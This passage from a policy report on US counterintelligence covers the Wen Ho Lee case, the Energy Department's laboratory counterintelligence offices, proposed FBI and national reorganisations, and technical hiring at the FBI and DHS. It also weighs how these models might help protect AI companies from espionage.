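The Energy Department then had a single investigator look for a suspect. The Department of Justice's *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry* says this work should have produced several names, but it produced only Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, and his wife Sylvia. The FBI had closed its own preliminary inquiry into Lee so that the department could go first. Two days after receiving the department's report in May 1996, the FBI opened a full investigation of the couple and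 looked at almost nobody else.

### One agent in Albuquerque

The case went to the FBI's Albuquerque office, where no more than one agent at a time worked on it regularly until December 1998, according to the Department of Justice's *Overview of the FBI's Handling of the Wen Ho Lee Investigation*. That agent also had to help with drug surveillance and bank robbery cases. Headquarters approved two more agents in July 1996, but when they arrived that November, fresh from training, local managers assigned both to ordinary criminal cases, including offences on Native American reservations. Headquarters staff who knew about this did not tell their senior managers, and one of them explained that nobody got ahead in the FBI by stabbing the heads of field offices in the back.

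The FBI's local managers had other duties, including investigating serious crimes on reservations, and Albuquerque's best-trained counterintelligence agent was busy with another, more secret case. The office had asked for more counterintelligence staff, but it ranked counterintelligence fourth among its own priorities, and headquarters refused. As a result, basic tasks took months or years. In March 1997 the office asked for Lee's credit card records from one bank, and it didn't notice for two years that it had received no reply.

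Bellows called the shortage of agents "a partial, but only a partial, explanation" for the lack of progress. A full squad would have obtained the bank records sooner but would still have worked from a false account of the loss.

### The case against Wen Ho Lee

In December 1998 the Energy Department, frustrated with the FBI, questioned Lee itself and gave him a lie detector test. For several weeks the FBI wrongly believed that he had passed. In January 1999 its Albuquerque office expressed doubt in a memo that he was the source of the leak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hearings Reveal FBI Had Doubts Lee Was China Spy*. Agents interrogated him anyway that March. One of them, on her superior's instructions, reminded him of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States had executed for atomic espionage.

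Investigators then discovered that Lee had copied classified computer files. Prosecutors charged him in December 1999 with mishandling nuclear secrets, but not with espionage. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count. The Congressional Research Service (2000) reported that by then the FBI's search had shifted towards missile secrets and the Pentagon's contractors. Michael Rochford, who helped conduct the FBI's review of the failure, concluded that thousands of people could have been responsible for the losses.

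Lee later wrote that nobody would have accused him of espionage if he had not been Chinese. Bellows found no evidence of racial bias in the department's choice of suspect and blamed careless methods. But the department's files named Lee in June 1995, before the department began looking for suspects, so the inquiry never fairly compared him with anyone else.

### The directive of 1998

President Clinton had ordered changes before the case against Lee became public. At that time the Energy Department's counterintelligence staff were scattered among its programme offices, and some observers considered the work grossly underfunded, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). In February 1998 Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61, which created an independent counterintelligence office under a senior FBI official who reported to the Energy Secretary and had direct access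 to the directors of the FBI and the CIA. The directive also separated counterintelligence from the department's intelligence office, which had given the FBI the misleading briefing.

Clinton (1999), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said that the department's counterintelligence budget had grown from $2 million to $31 million since 1995. Even without adjusting for inflation, $31 million is more than twice what the SECURE programme now gets each year to help every American university.

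Congress complicated the arrangement in 1999 when it created the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-independent body within the department, to run the weapons programme, and gave it a second counterintelligence office. The two offices shared headquarters staff but answered to different bosses. The Senate Intelligence Committee complained in 2002 that this split was harming the management of investigations. Congress abolished the second office a few years later, and the department merged the remaining one with its intelligence office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence (OICI)* (2024).

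The merger ended the confusion but also undid the separation that PDD-61 had ordered. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Reform at the Department of Energy* (2009) discussed restoring that separation as one option for Congress.

The combined office now has nearly 30 branches around the country and supports 17 laboratories. Its budget is classified, and the department does not publish how many counterintelligence officers it employs.

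### A laboratory office at work

Much of the work concerns visitors. When a physicist wants to host a researcher from abroad, the department checks the visitor's name against government records, and visitors from countries it considers sensitive may face further counterintelligence review. The physicist knows what the visitor would see, while the counterintelligence officer may know that the visitor's institute works for a foreign army. Since 2018 officers have also used a table that rates the risks of foreign involvement in emerging fields, including AI and quantum computing. The office's director explained in *Testimony of Jay Tilden* (2025) that the laboratory can withdraw access later if the risk changes.

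Officers also brief scientists before trips to sensitive countries on how a recruiter might approach them and which devices to leave at home. After the trip, they ask who seemed unusually curious, and about what. One odd question at a conference means little, but if several colleagues hear the same question in different cities, it may reveal where a foreign research programme is stuck.

Staff must also report certain relationships with foreigners. Scientists objected when the department tightened this rule after 1998, and its counterintelligence office admitted in a notice to staff that it had not explained the need for the rule as well as it had hoped (Department of Energy).

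A laboratory counterintelligence officer who cannot judge whether a file matters can often ask a specialist in the next building, which is the office's main advantage over an FBI squad. The Kindred Spirit investigation shows how an agency can waste that advantage. The specialists should write down their own conclusions and explain them to the investigators in person.

A 1994 law requires federal agencies to tell the FBI immediately if classified information may have reached a foreign power, and to consult it about what they do next. The FBI can then take over the investigation. So even if a laboratory office supplies better leads, it still depends on an FBI field office having time to follow them, and the FBI's Albuquerque office did not have time.

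At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025), Charles Durant of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said that some scientists lack security clearances and some cannot recognise when their work has military uses. He wanted a trusted security partner with a clearance inside the research system to point out risks early.

### What auditors and Congress have found

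In June 2026, Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee wrote to the Energy Secretary about Chinese nationals at the laboratories. The letter (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026) cites the department's figures for the 2025 fiscal year: about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 employees. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. The senators called this a sign of "severe vulnerabilities", but the letter does not identify any theft, and many of these people presumably work on research that the laboratories intend to publish.

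In January 2026, Cotton warned that vetting Chinese scientists could overwhelm the office's screeners, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A month earlier, Tilden had told Congress that thorough vetting and continuous monitoring required "significantly enhanced" oversight and coordination. He also asked for computer systems that connect easily to one another, which suggests that the existing ones do not.

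GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023), the most detailed audit, examined the department's programme against insider threats. More than eight years after the programme began, the department had still not implemented seven required measures. The security office was in charge of the programme, but the counterintelligence office controlled incident analysis and response. By May 2026 the department had carried out five of GAO's seven recommendations and put a single analysis centre under the programme's head. It had not finished a system for tracking auditors' findings, and GAO was waiting to see whether the programme would get the staff and money it needed.

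NY1's *Watchdog urges Energy Dept to improve nuclear security protections* (2023) reported that the missing measures included monitoring classified networks. The director of national intelligence had raised this with the Energy Department in March 2022, more than two decades after investigators discovered what Lee had copied.

Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the laboratories in President Trump's first term, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that the security rules left officials and laboratory staff too much room for interpretation (*Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025). At the same hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Martin Heinrich, was more worried about the administration's recent layoffs of 1,800 Energy Department employees, some of whom it was already trying to rehire.

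The Energy Department's inspector general found that Sandia National Laboratories had skipped required counterintelligence reviews of important research deals, according to *Labs sloppy security for classified tech* (2004).

No public record shows how many spies the laboratory offices have caught or approaches they have stopped. The audits mostly check whether the department follows its own rules, so the case for the model rests more on its design than on proven results.

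### Would it work at an AI company?

At a weapons laboratory like Los Alamos, the government owns the site and the secrets. Most staff have clearances and accept monitoring and travel reporting as conditions of the job. Since 2025, citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran have needed a waiver to enter non-public areas there. An AI company that adopted the same rule would lose some of its best researchers.

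The department's science laboratories are a better comparison. They do a great deal of open research and host thousands of foreign scientists, and counterintelligence officers work there too. This suggests that the model does not require every employee to be a cleared American.

Even so, clearances would be a problem. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) points out that only American citizens can obtain some of the clearances that AI emergencies would require. A government officer at an AI company might know that a foreign service was targeting an engineer but be unable to tell the engineer's manager because the manager is Canadian. The officer would need the intelligence agencies to quickly approve an unclassified version of the warning. The 1994 law would not help either, because it covers classified information held by federal agencies, and an AI company's trade secrets are usually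 neither classified nor held by the government.

AI companies are already building part of the national laboratories' model themselves. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). At the salaries Ma reports, Anthropic's 2026 counterintelligence hires would cost roughly $7 million to $17 million a year, which a leading AI company can easily afford. But former officers lose access to current intelligence when they leave government, so the companies mainly lack a dependable exchange of information with the intelligence agencies.

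Distrust could prevent that exchange. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed controls on foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and locked out its own foreign employees until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* adds that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American AI companies from the most advanced models. After these events, a foreign engineer might not want to tell a government officer about an awkward conversation in Shanghai.

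### What a voluntary version would need

Feith proposes a graduated partnership in which companies with important technology would get threat intelligence, a named counterintelligence contact, voluntary security assessments and advice on insider threats. They would take on stronger duties only if they accepted classified information or sensitive government contracts. He also argues that founders who call for help must get something useful, which is probably the hardest part to guarantee while FBI squads are understaffed.

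The history of the laboratories suggests some additions. The officer inside the company should be its own employee, with a clearance and a named FBI agent to call. When something goes missing, the engineers who understand it should brief that agent directly, and an outside specialist should check their estimate of its value. The FBI should also have to say within a few days whether it will take the case, because in 1995 it left the Energy Department to investigate for months and then accepted the result.

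Travel briefings would be an easy place to start, provided the company offers them to everyone. An American engineer on holiday in Beijing is also worth recruiting for Chinese intelligence, and Chinese staff would feel accused if only they were briefed.

Small companies could share a counterintelligence officer. RAND, a policy research organisation, studied security rules in seven fields, including the nuclear industry, and warns that overly strict requirements could slow innovation and create barriers for small firms.

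### Civil liberties and employment law

Staff may have little choice about taking part in a programme their company joined voluntarily, especially if refusing to talk to the officer looks suspicious. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but generally not those by a private company. But if a company reads an employee's messages at the FBI's request, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and exclude the evidence. The company would therefore have to decide for itself what to search, and the FBI would need warrants for anything more.

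Federal law bans employment discrimination based on national origin, except in jobs that require a security clearance under federal rules. Most AI jobs do not require one. A company that kept Chinese-born engineers away from its model weights as a precaution could expect to be sued. It could instead restrict access according to what each job requires, and investigate behaviour such as unexplained downloads.

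AI companies would also be mostly barred from using lie detector tests, though this is a small loss given how badly officials misread Lee's test. A 1988 law prevents most private employers from using lie detectors for routine screening, although it lets the government test the Energy Department's weapons contractors for counterintelligence purposes. An AI company could request a test only in narrow circumstances, such as after a specific theft when it had reasonable grounds to suspect the employee.

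Tilden says that the department's reviews of research grants focus on individual behaviour and do not discriminate by race or national origin, but GAO's *Research Security* (2026) concluded that agencies should assess their safeguards against discrimination. A programme at AI companies could assess its own safeguards by publishing how many people it referred to the FBI, how many of those referrals came to nothing, and whether those that did mostly involved people of one nationality.

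Some employees would also fear that the officer would be used to hunt for leaks. A person who copies internal documents to warn the public about a dangerous model can look much like a spy in the download records. The agreement between the company and the FBI should therefore require evidence of a foreign link before the officer passes on an employee's name.

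## Plans to reorganise counterintelligence around technology

Even an AI company with its own counterintelligence officer needs a government contact, and three recent plans would change who that is. In June 2026 President Trump told the FBI to work out how many people it would need to enlarge a team that protects quantum research. The House Intelligence Committee has voted to put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of counterintelligence across the government. David Feith wants the intelligence agencies to identify companies that become worth spying on and offer them help. None of these plans publicly commits money to new investigators.

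### The FBI's quantum team

Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers. A powerful enough one could break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and state secrets. Many experts expect that risk in the 2030s, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House expected to direct intelligence agencies to protect quantum research* (2026). Michael McLaughlin, a former counterintelligence chief in a US Cyber Command unit, told the site that the quantum field was a "soft target" because it was small, open and extremely valuable. A foreign state could recruit a researcher, win over a supplier or buy a laboratory through a private equity fund.

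The FBI announced its Quantum Information Science Counterintelligence Protection Team in April 2024. *FBI Warns of Foreign Adversary Threat to Quantum Technology* (Baker, 2024) described the team as a mix of security and quantum professionals, which gives it more technical knowledge than most counterintelligence squads can call on. According to the bureau's statement, which EEDesignIt reprinted as *Safeguarding Quantum Science and Technology*, the team belongs to the National Counterintelligence Task Force and brings the FBI together with other intelligence and security agencies. Its size is not public.

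The public record mostly shows outreach. The team was scheduled to explain the threats and its own work at a conference for quantum businesses in January 2026 (Holland & Knight's *Quantum Technology* (2026)). Local FBI offices also do some outreach. In 2024 the Chicago office and a regional group of quantum companies and universities held a one-day meeting at Fermilab, a national physics laboratory, for researchers and agents to get to know each other. The group planned to appoint its own contact person for the FBI if it won a federal grant, according to the Chicago Quantum Exchange's *FBI Chicago, Bloch Quantum Tech Hub partner to secure region’s quantum assets*.

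At that meeting the FBI said that more than half of the American quantum workforce was foreign-born. A team that treated foreign birth as a warning sign would therefore frighten off most of the people whose tips it needs.

### What the 2026 order requires

*White House Releases Executive Orders on Quantum Computing* (Willrich, 2026) summarises two orders that the White House released on 22 June. One prepares agencies to defend against attacks on encryption. The other, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (White House, 2026), contains the instruction to the FBI.

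The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ushers in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), overstates that instruction by saying the order "directs the expansion" of the team. The order's text in the Federal Register (2026) says only that the FBI director "shall propose" the "staffing requirements to expand" the team. The proposal goes to the president's science adviser, national security adviser and budget director, and the FBI must coordinate it with seven other officials, including the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA.

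A report on the proposal was due within 60 days, by 21 August 2026. No staffing figure has become public since then. Everything in the order is also subject to funding from Congress, so the FBI could meet its deadline without hiring anyone.

Under the order, the larger team would coordinate protection against foreign threats, including hacking, and share more threat information with companies and universities. Other agencies would have to coordinate with the team whenever they offered quantum researchers security advice. That rule costs almost nothing and would help small companies, which might otherwise get different advice from the FBI, the Energy Department and the Pentagon in the same month. The order does not mention investigating thefts, which would presumably remain with the FBI's field offices.

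Another clause could help the FBI's team recruit physicists, though it doesn't mention counterintelligence. It gave the government's personnel office 90 days, until 20 September, to write a strategy for hiring and keeping quantum specialists across government, possibly with special pay rates.

A useful quantum team can be small because the field's talent is concentrated in a few places. It might need about ten people: two physicists who could check each other's work, two or three analysts, and an agent in each of half a dozen research centres. This is a rough guess, since nobody outside government knows how many leads the team receives. Where the FBI finds these people matters more than how many it finds. Lucas (2026) reported for NPR, in *FBI counterintelligence squads are now severely understaffed, as threats only grow*, that these squads are short of staff. If the team's agents came from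 them, the FBI would have more people to warn laboratories but fewer to investigate thefts.

### Whether AI has an equivalent

In July 2026, Defense One observed that AI had no counterintelligence framework to match the one for quantum technology. As far as the public record shows, this was still true in early December.

The closest AI equivalent to the quantum order is NSPM-11, the June memorandum that offers willing AI companies security partnerships with the NSA and other agencies. In some ways it promises companies more than the quantum order does. But its partnership clause does not include the FBI, whereas the quantum order puts one FBI team in charge of coordinating advice and requires someone to calculate how many people that team needs.

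The gap has not stopped agencies from working together. The NSA, the FBI and CISA issued their joint warning about distillation in September without any special framework. But warning a whole industry is a one-off task, while a company that suspects an employee needs a particular agent who will still be in the job next month.

The newest commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter described it in November as voluntary. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could make theft harder if they cover who can copy model weights.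 But companies and their auditors are responsible for the announced steps, and none gives a government agency counterintelligence staff for AI.

Congress may fill part of the gap. The House Intelligence Committee's bill for the 2027 fiscal year would write the NSA's AI Security Center into law, expand its role and improve information sharing about AI threats, according to CyberScoop. It would also create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, but Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) describes the role mainly as advising on AI strategy, not protecting AI companies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department. Such an office could be valuable after the Nvidia affair, because Commerce decides which advanced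 chips may go to China.

### The House bill

The House committee's most ambitious plan is a year older. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, put it into the intelligence bill for the 2026 fiscal year as the Strategic Enhancement of Counterintelligence and Unifying Reform Efforts Act, or SECURE Act. It is unrelated to the SECURE programme that advises universities.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would turn the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates but does not run cases, into a National Counterintelligence Center that could "direct, coordinate, and carry out" counterintelligence work itself. The new centre would stay within the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and its head would need Senate confirmation.

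The head of the centre could order any intelligence agency, including the FBI's intelligence staff, to carry out a counterintelligence activity, or forbid it to begin one without the centre's agreement. The centre could see all of the agencies' counterintelligence information, including details of investigations and operations, and place a liaison officer inside each agency. Agencies would have to tell the centre promptly about every counterintelligence investigation they opened and every arrest they planned. The Attorney General would still decide whom to prosecute.

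The centre would also have to provide counterintelligence training and set up a system for sharing information about suspected foreign spies with private organisations, two duties that might interest AI companies. It would also take charge of the National Counterintelligence Task Force, which includes the FBI's quantum team. If the bill had become law before the quantum order, Trump would have been asking the FBI to propose staff for a team within a task force that the FBI did not run.

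The bill mostly moves people who already work for the government. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Director of National Intelligence would transfer the office's counterintelligence staff to the centre. For 180 days, the centre's director could also move staff and money from other intelligence agencies after consulting their leaders. The director would have to tell Congress within 30 days of each transfer. The counterintelligence part of the bill creates only one new post, that of the centre's director. Most of the bill's spending figures are in a classified schedule, which might fund more staff, though nothing in the public text suggests it does.

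That power to transfer staff could weaken the squads that would investigate a theft from an AI company. A new centre would need experienced people quickly, and the FBI has many of them. Any agents transferred to coordinate investigations would no longer be available to carry them out.

### The argument over who should lead

Crawford's main complaint is that American counterintelligence waits too long to act. In a Washington Times interview that ACISAA reprinted, he said, "We’re always kind of looking for this smoking gun evidence", and argued that agencies should be taking "proactive steps". David Szady made much the same criticism of the FBI in 2002, but he thought the bureau could fix the problem itself.

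The House Intelligence Committee's *U.S. Counterintelligence Reform Cannot Wait* (2025) collects expert support for reform and warns of an intelligence failure on the scale of September 2001. One of the experts, Colin Pascal, a former operations director for an Army counterintelligence unit, says the United States fails to act offensively as well as defensively. Offensive work includes feeding a foreign service false information. To do this with AI research, a centre would need engineers who could write a convincing training log with a hidden flaw, and the bill does not specify where they would come from.

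In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the FBI had told Congress in a letter that it "strongly" opposed the plan (Political Wire, *FBI Opposes Gabbard Role in Counterintelligence*, 2025). Firstpost described the letter as part of a pushback led by FBI director Kash Patel against Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. CIA officials shared many of the FBI's misgivings, according to NBC News (*FBI slams House proposal to grant Tulsi Gabbard leading role on counterintelligence*). The FBI and Gabbard's office then issued a joint statement that they were "united in working with Congress", without saying whether they agreed about the bill.

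This was opposition from inside the administration. The White House itself does not appear to have taken a formal position.

The journalist Kessler (2025) objects in *Risking a National Security Disaster* that the Director of National Intelligence's office has no law enforcement powers. That is true, and the bill would not give the centre's staff power to arrest or search. An investigation that began there would eventually need the FBI, and agents who joined late would know less about the case.

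Frank Montoya, the retired agent who took Szady's methods to Milwaukee, is more worried about civil liberties. Montoya, who also once led counterintelligence for the Director of National Intelligence, told The Bulwark that moving decisions out of the Justice Department was "really dangerous" and could create a domestic spy agency with even less transparency. A committee spokesperson replied that the FBI would keep its power to investigate and that the bill was meant to bring "all of the tools to the table".

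Montoya has reason for concern, because the text would add "investigate" to the legal definition of counterintelligence and then allow the centre to carry out counterintelligence activities. Together, those clauses could let intelligence officials open their own inquiries into people in the United States. The spokesperson is right that the FBI could still investigate, but the centre could make it wait for permission. Agents had about two days to reach Linwei Ding before his flight to Beijing, and a slow reply from Washington could have prevented the search.

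Some supporters of the bill also make a civil liberties argument. The Washington Examiner's *Follow Rick Crawford’s plan to fix counterintelligence* says that the FBI leads counterintelligence through historical accident and holds too much power. It argues that a separate domestic service without arrest powers would be better, an idea that Congress passed over after the September 2001 attacks. Separating surveillance from arrest powers protects people only if someone outside the new service checks what it watches. The bill requires regular reports to the congressional intelligence committees, which do much of their work in secret.

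A stronger centre might have helped in a case like Jensen Huang's, where several agencies each had some of the information but nobody warned him. The centre's head could have ordered the FBI to give him a defensive briefing. But the centre's head and the FBI's director would serve the same president, and Trump reportedly knew about the problem and didn't want to get involved.

### What the centre would need

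The duty to report every investigation would create a lot of work. In 2020 the FBI was opening about 876 China cases a year, and these made up almost half of its open counterintelligence cases. If it opened other cases at a similar rate, the centre would receive about 1,750 notices a year from the FBI alone, or about seven every working day.

An analyst who spent half a day on each notice would need 875 days to read them all, which is a year's work for about four people. If the centre had to approve each investigation and spent two days on each one, the work would occupy about 16 people for a year. That staffing looks manageable, but it would cover only the paperwork, and only if the readers understood the cases. A notice about stolen machine learning code would need a specialist, as it would at the FBI.

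The existing centre would have to provide these people, but it was already shrinking in 2025, as Government Executive reported. Congress would be giving a weakened office authority over agencies that know far more about their own cases. The office would have to either accept the agencies' judgement or delay their work while it learned about the cases.

### Where the bill stands

The House Intelligence Committee passed the bill on 10 September 2025 (House Intelligence Committee, 2025) and sent it to the full House that November. As of August 2026, PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, listed no recorded votes on the bill and no cosponsors. The lack of cosponsors means little for a bill that a committee chairman writes on the committee's behalf.

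The bill was meant for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The committee approved a new version for 2027 on 20 July 2026, and Crawford stressed the "global AI race" (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). ExecutiveGov lists "counterintelligence reforms" among the new bill's contents but doesn't describe them. The House is therefore unlikely to pass the older bill as it stands, though its main idea could return.

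### Feith's technology mission

Feith focuses more on the companies that need protection than on which official should be in charge. In testimony to the House Intelligence Committee in summer 2026, Feith says a start-up can become strategically important within months, for example when a prototype starts working or a new material turns out to be essential for missiles. Feith calls this crossing a "counterintelligence threshold" and says the government should notice it before Beijing does.

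Under this plan, the intelligence agencies would lead a formal technology mission with the FBI and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Together they would continually track which companies had become important and how China was trying to gain access to them. Feith's proposed graduated partnership would begin once a company crossed the threshold. It would include named contacts, voluntary assessments and help with judging foreign investors and partners.

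Feith proposes a lasting agreement under which the government would give the leading AI companies classified threat intelligence, help investigate incidents and support staff vetting. In return, the companies would have to meet serious standards for controlling access, monitoring their systems and checking suppliers. NSPM-11 already offers companies part of this. Feith's main additions are the standards and a search for smaller companies the government has overlooked.

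A threshold is sensible because no agency can look after every start-up, but Feith does not say where it lies. For an AI company, the government could consider how capable its models are, how much computing power it uses, or whether it has found a training method that its rivals lack. Computing power is the easiest of these to measure from outside, and a new training method is the hardest, though it may be what a foreign service wants most. Somebody who reads machine learning papers for a living might recognise the importance of a new method where an official with a checklist would probably miss it.

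The threshold could also reveal which companies American intelligence considers important. A list of those companies would be worth stealing, and a small firm that suddenly began receiving visits from the FBI might attract the attention it was trying to avoid. Agents could reduce these risks by offering basic briefings widely and keeping the list secret.

Feith says the government should "build better capacities" where it lacks those it needs, but the testimony gives no staff numbers. The table estimates what the mission might need if 300 companies were over the threshold. The ten fields are AI and the nine kinds of start-up Feith lists, such as space, fusion and biotechnology. The rate for security assessments comes from the DCSA, whose staff of about 470 carried out some 4,600 reviews of defence contractors in a year.

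| Task | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting important companies | Two specialists in each of ten fields | 20 |
| Named contacts | One agent for every 15 companies | 20 |
| Voluntary security assessments | One per company each year, at ten per employee | 30 |
| Total | | 70 |

The true number could easily be twice as high. The DCSA inspects contractors against a fixed set of rules, and no such rules exist for AI companies, so a first visit to one would take longer. The total also leaves out the squads that would investigate whatever the contacts heard about, and vetting, which depends on how many employees the companies want checked.

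Seventy people is still a modest number for the federal government, fewer than the 90 extra counterintelligence agents that the FBI requested for 2027. Most of the 70 could come from existing careers in investigation and security. The 20 specialists would be much harder to find, and those in AI would also have job offers from the companies they would be protecting.

The government could try the idea on a small scale without waiting for Congress. Trump could issue an order for AI modelled on the quantum one, but tell the FBI to name an agent for each leading AI company by a fixed date and to publish how many of those agents work on nothing else. The minimum standards due in January could require each company to name a person for that agent to call. Because there are so few leading companies, this would take perhaps ten agents and two or three machine learning specialists. The trial would also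 show whether companies call when they have a problem, which the government should find out before it sets up a mission for 300 companies.

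## Hiring and training technical staff at the FBI and Homeland Security

Technical specialists would be the hardest staff to recruit under any of the plans to reorganise counterintelligence. The FBI has been trying to recruit them for its cyber investigations since 2012, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened a special hiring system for them in 2021. Both hired far fewer than planned, and low pay was only one of the reasons.

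### The FBI's cyber agents and computer scientists

Thirteen of 36 FBI agents who investigated computer break-ins affecting national security told auditors they did not have the technical skills that the FBI's Cyber Division considered necessary, and five did not think they could investigate these cases effectively. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) interviewed the agents at 10 field offices and published its findings in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Ability to Address the National Security Cyber Intrusion Threat* (2011). In four of the offices, agents said they had received cases beyond their technical ability. The sample was small, and the agents were judging themselves. But few people understate their skills to an auditor, so the true share of agents without these skills may have been higher.

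The FBI also rotated agents between field offices, so an office could lose someone who understood a difficult case and have to give it to a newcomer who did not. The auditors asked the FBI to reconsider this policy and to consider setting up regional hubs of experts. The FBI later gave them evidence that it had dealt with all their recommendations.

In 2012 the FBI launched its Next Generation Cyber Initiative. It initially budgeted $314 million and 1,333 posts for the initiative in the 2014 fiscal year, and planned to put at least one computer scientist in each of its 56 field offices. By January 2015, 52 of its 134 computer scientist posts were vacant and five field offices had no computer scientist, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of Its Next Generation Cyber Initiative* (2015). FBI officials blamed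 the budget cuts and hiring freeze of 2013, but the head of the Cyber Division also acknowledged that the bureau could not match private sector pay.

An FBI personnel official told the auditors that a recruitment event might attract 5,000 interested people, of whom about 2,000 would be eligible, and the FBI would hire about two. These are round numbers, and they cover agents as well as other staff. Taken literally, they mean the FBI would have needed 26 such events to fill its 52 vacancies. Employees had to be American citizens who had not used marijuana in the previous three years or any other illegal drug in the previous ten. The FBI has since cut the marijuana period to one year.

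The bureau did better at training its existing staff. It bought courses from the SANS Institute, a private cybersecurity training company, and FBI cyber staff consistently told the auditors that these were the best available. It also paid for a few employees to take a two-year master's degree in information technology at Carnegie Mellon University, in return for three more years of work on cyber investigations. Eight employees were enrolled at the time of the audit, and the FBI planned to allow up to 15.

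The initiative also limited the FBI's Cyber Division to computer intrusions and moved its intellectual property programme to the criminal division, which could cause trouble for AI companies. An employee who copies files he has permission to open, as Linwei Ding did at Google, has not committed an intrusion, so a counterintelligence squad would normally investigate him. But the FBI hired its computer scientists for the cyber task forces, and the squad would have to borrow one.

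In DOJ OIG's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), FBI staff said that many people with the right technical skills failed the background investigation and that employees who were not agents had fewer chances of promotion. The Justice Department's chief AI officer told the auditors that hiring and keeping technical staff was the department's biggest obstacle to adopting AI. He added that the department had not used its existing legal powers to attract such staff, and he praised other agencies for creating a separate pay scale for cyber jobs. The audit covered the use of AI rather than its theft, but the FBI needs many of the same people to counter theft. DOJ OIG (2026) cited the audit in its list of the department's main challenges.

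The FBI's budget request for 2027 suggests that the bureau still puts agents ahead of technical staff. It justified the $15 million it requested for recruitment, retention and relocation payments partly by its need for people with scientific and technical skills. But the funding table labels the whole sum "Special Agent Retainment Incentive". If that label is right, computer scientists will get none of it. The public staffing tables list at least 19 new computer scientists among 2,050 new posts. More may be in the classified part of the request, which covers 152 new cyber posts and the 154 for counterintelligence.

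### Homeland Security's hiring system

In 2014, Congress authorised DHS to set up a special system for hiring cyber staff, which the department launched in 2021 as the Cybersecurity Talent Management System. The system is exempt from many federal rules on competitive hiring and pay, Federal News Network reported. DHS based salaries on each person's skills and intended them to compete with private-sector pay, according to HSToday's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System Rule Advances New DHS Cybersecurity Service*. At launch, the department could pay up to the vice president's salary, then $255,800, and more in exceptional cases.

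DHS described its hiring process in a notice for senior cybersecurity engineers that was open until 21 July 2026. Applicants do not need a degree. They first complete an online questionnaire about how they like to work and a simulation of office problems, neither of which requires cybersecurity knowledge. Those who pass take a supervised technical test of up to two and a half hours, based on realistic cyber problems. DHS then checks their experience, interviews them and makes a tentative offer before beginning the background investigation. Test results last for a year, so an office with a vacancy can choose from people who have already passed.

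A similar test could work well for machine learning, because many good engineers are largely self-taught. But the agency would need an outside specialist to write it and would need to update it often.

The results have been poor. By August 2022 DHS had hired four people through the system, against a goal of 150 offers by the end of September. Another 17 had accepted jobs and were waiting for background checks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent* (2022). The total reached 80 in April 2023, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). By June 2024 the department had made 345 offers and hired 189 people, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*.

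DHS hired about nine people a month between August 2022 and April 2023, and about eight a month over the following 14 months. Hiring didn't speed up over time, which a slow launch can't explain. At eight a month, the department would need more than 20 years to reach the 2,000 hires it had estimated. DHS's inspector general put the total at only several hundred, according to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*.

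Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot* (2024) reported that Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, acknowledged the program's poor start at a hearing in June 2024. The first hire had taken six months. ExecutiveGov reported that 94 per cent of recruits stayed for two years, but only four people had joined by August 2022, so hardly any recruits could have completed two years by the time of the hearing.

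The system is still running in 2026, and DHS lists five offices that use it, including the cyber defence agency CISA, the emergency management agency and the immigration agency ICE. ICE's acting chief information officer said in November 2025 that his office would "exploit" the system further to meet the demands of the deportation campaign, according to Nextgov/FCW's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025). If the FBI copied the system, it would also need a rule to keep recruits on the work it hired them for.

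It is hard to say which parts are worth copying, because GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce Management* found that none of the departments it studied had evaluated whether their efforts to fix their cyber staffing problems had worked. Still, DHS struggled despite having more freedom over pay than the FBI has used, so the FBI should not expect a new pay scale to fill its posts without faster vetting.

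### What keeps specialists out

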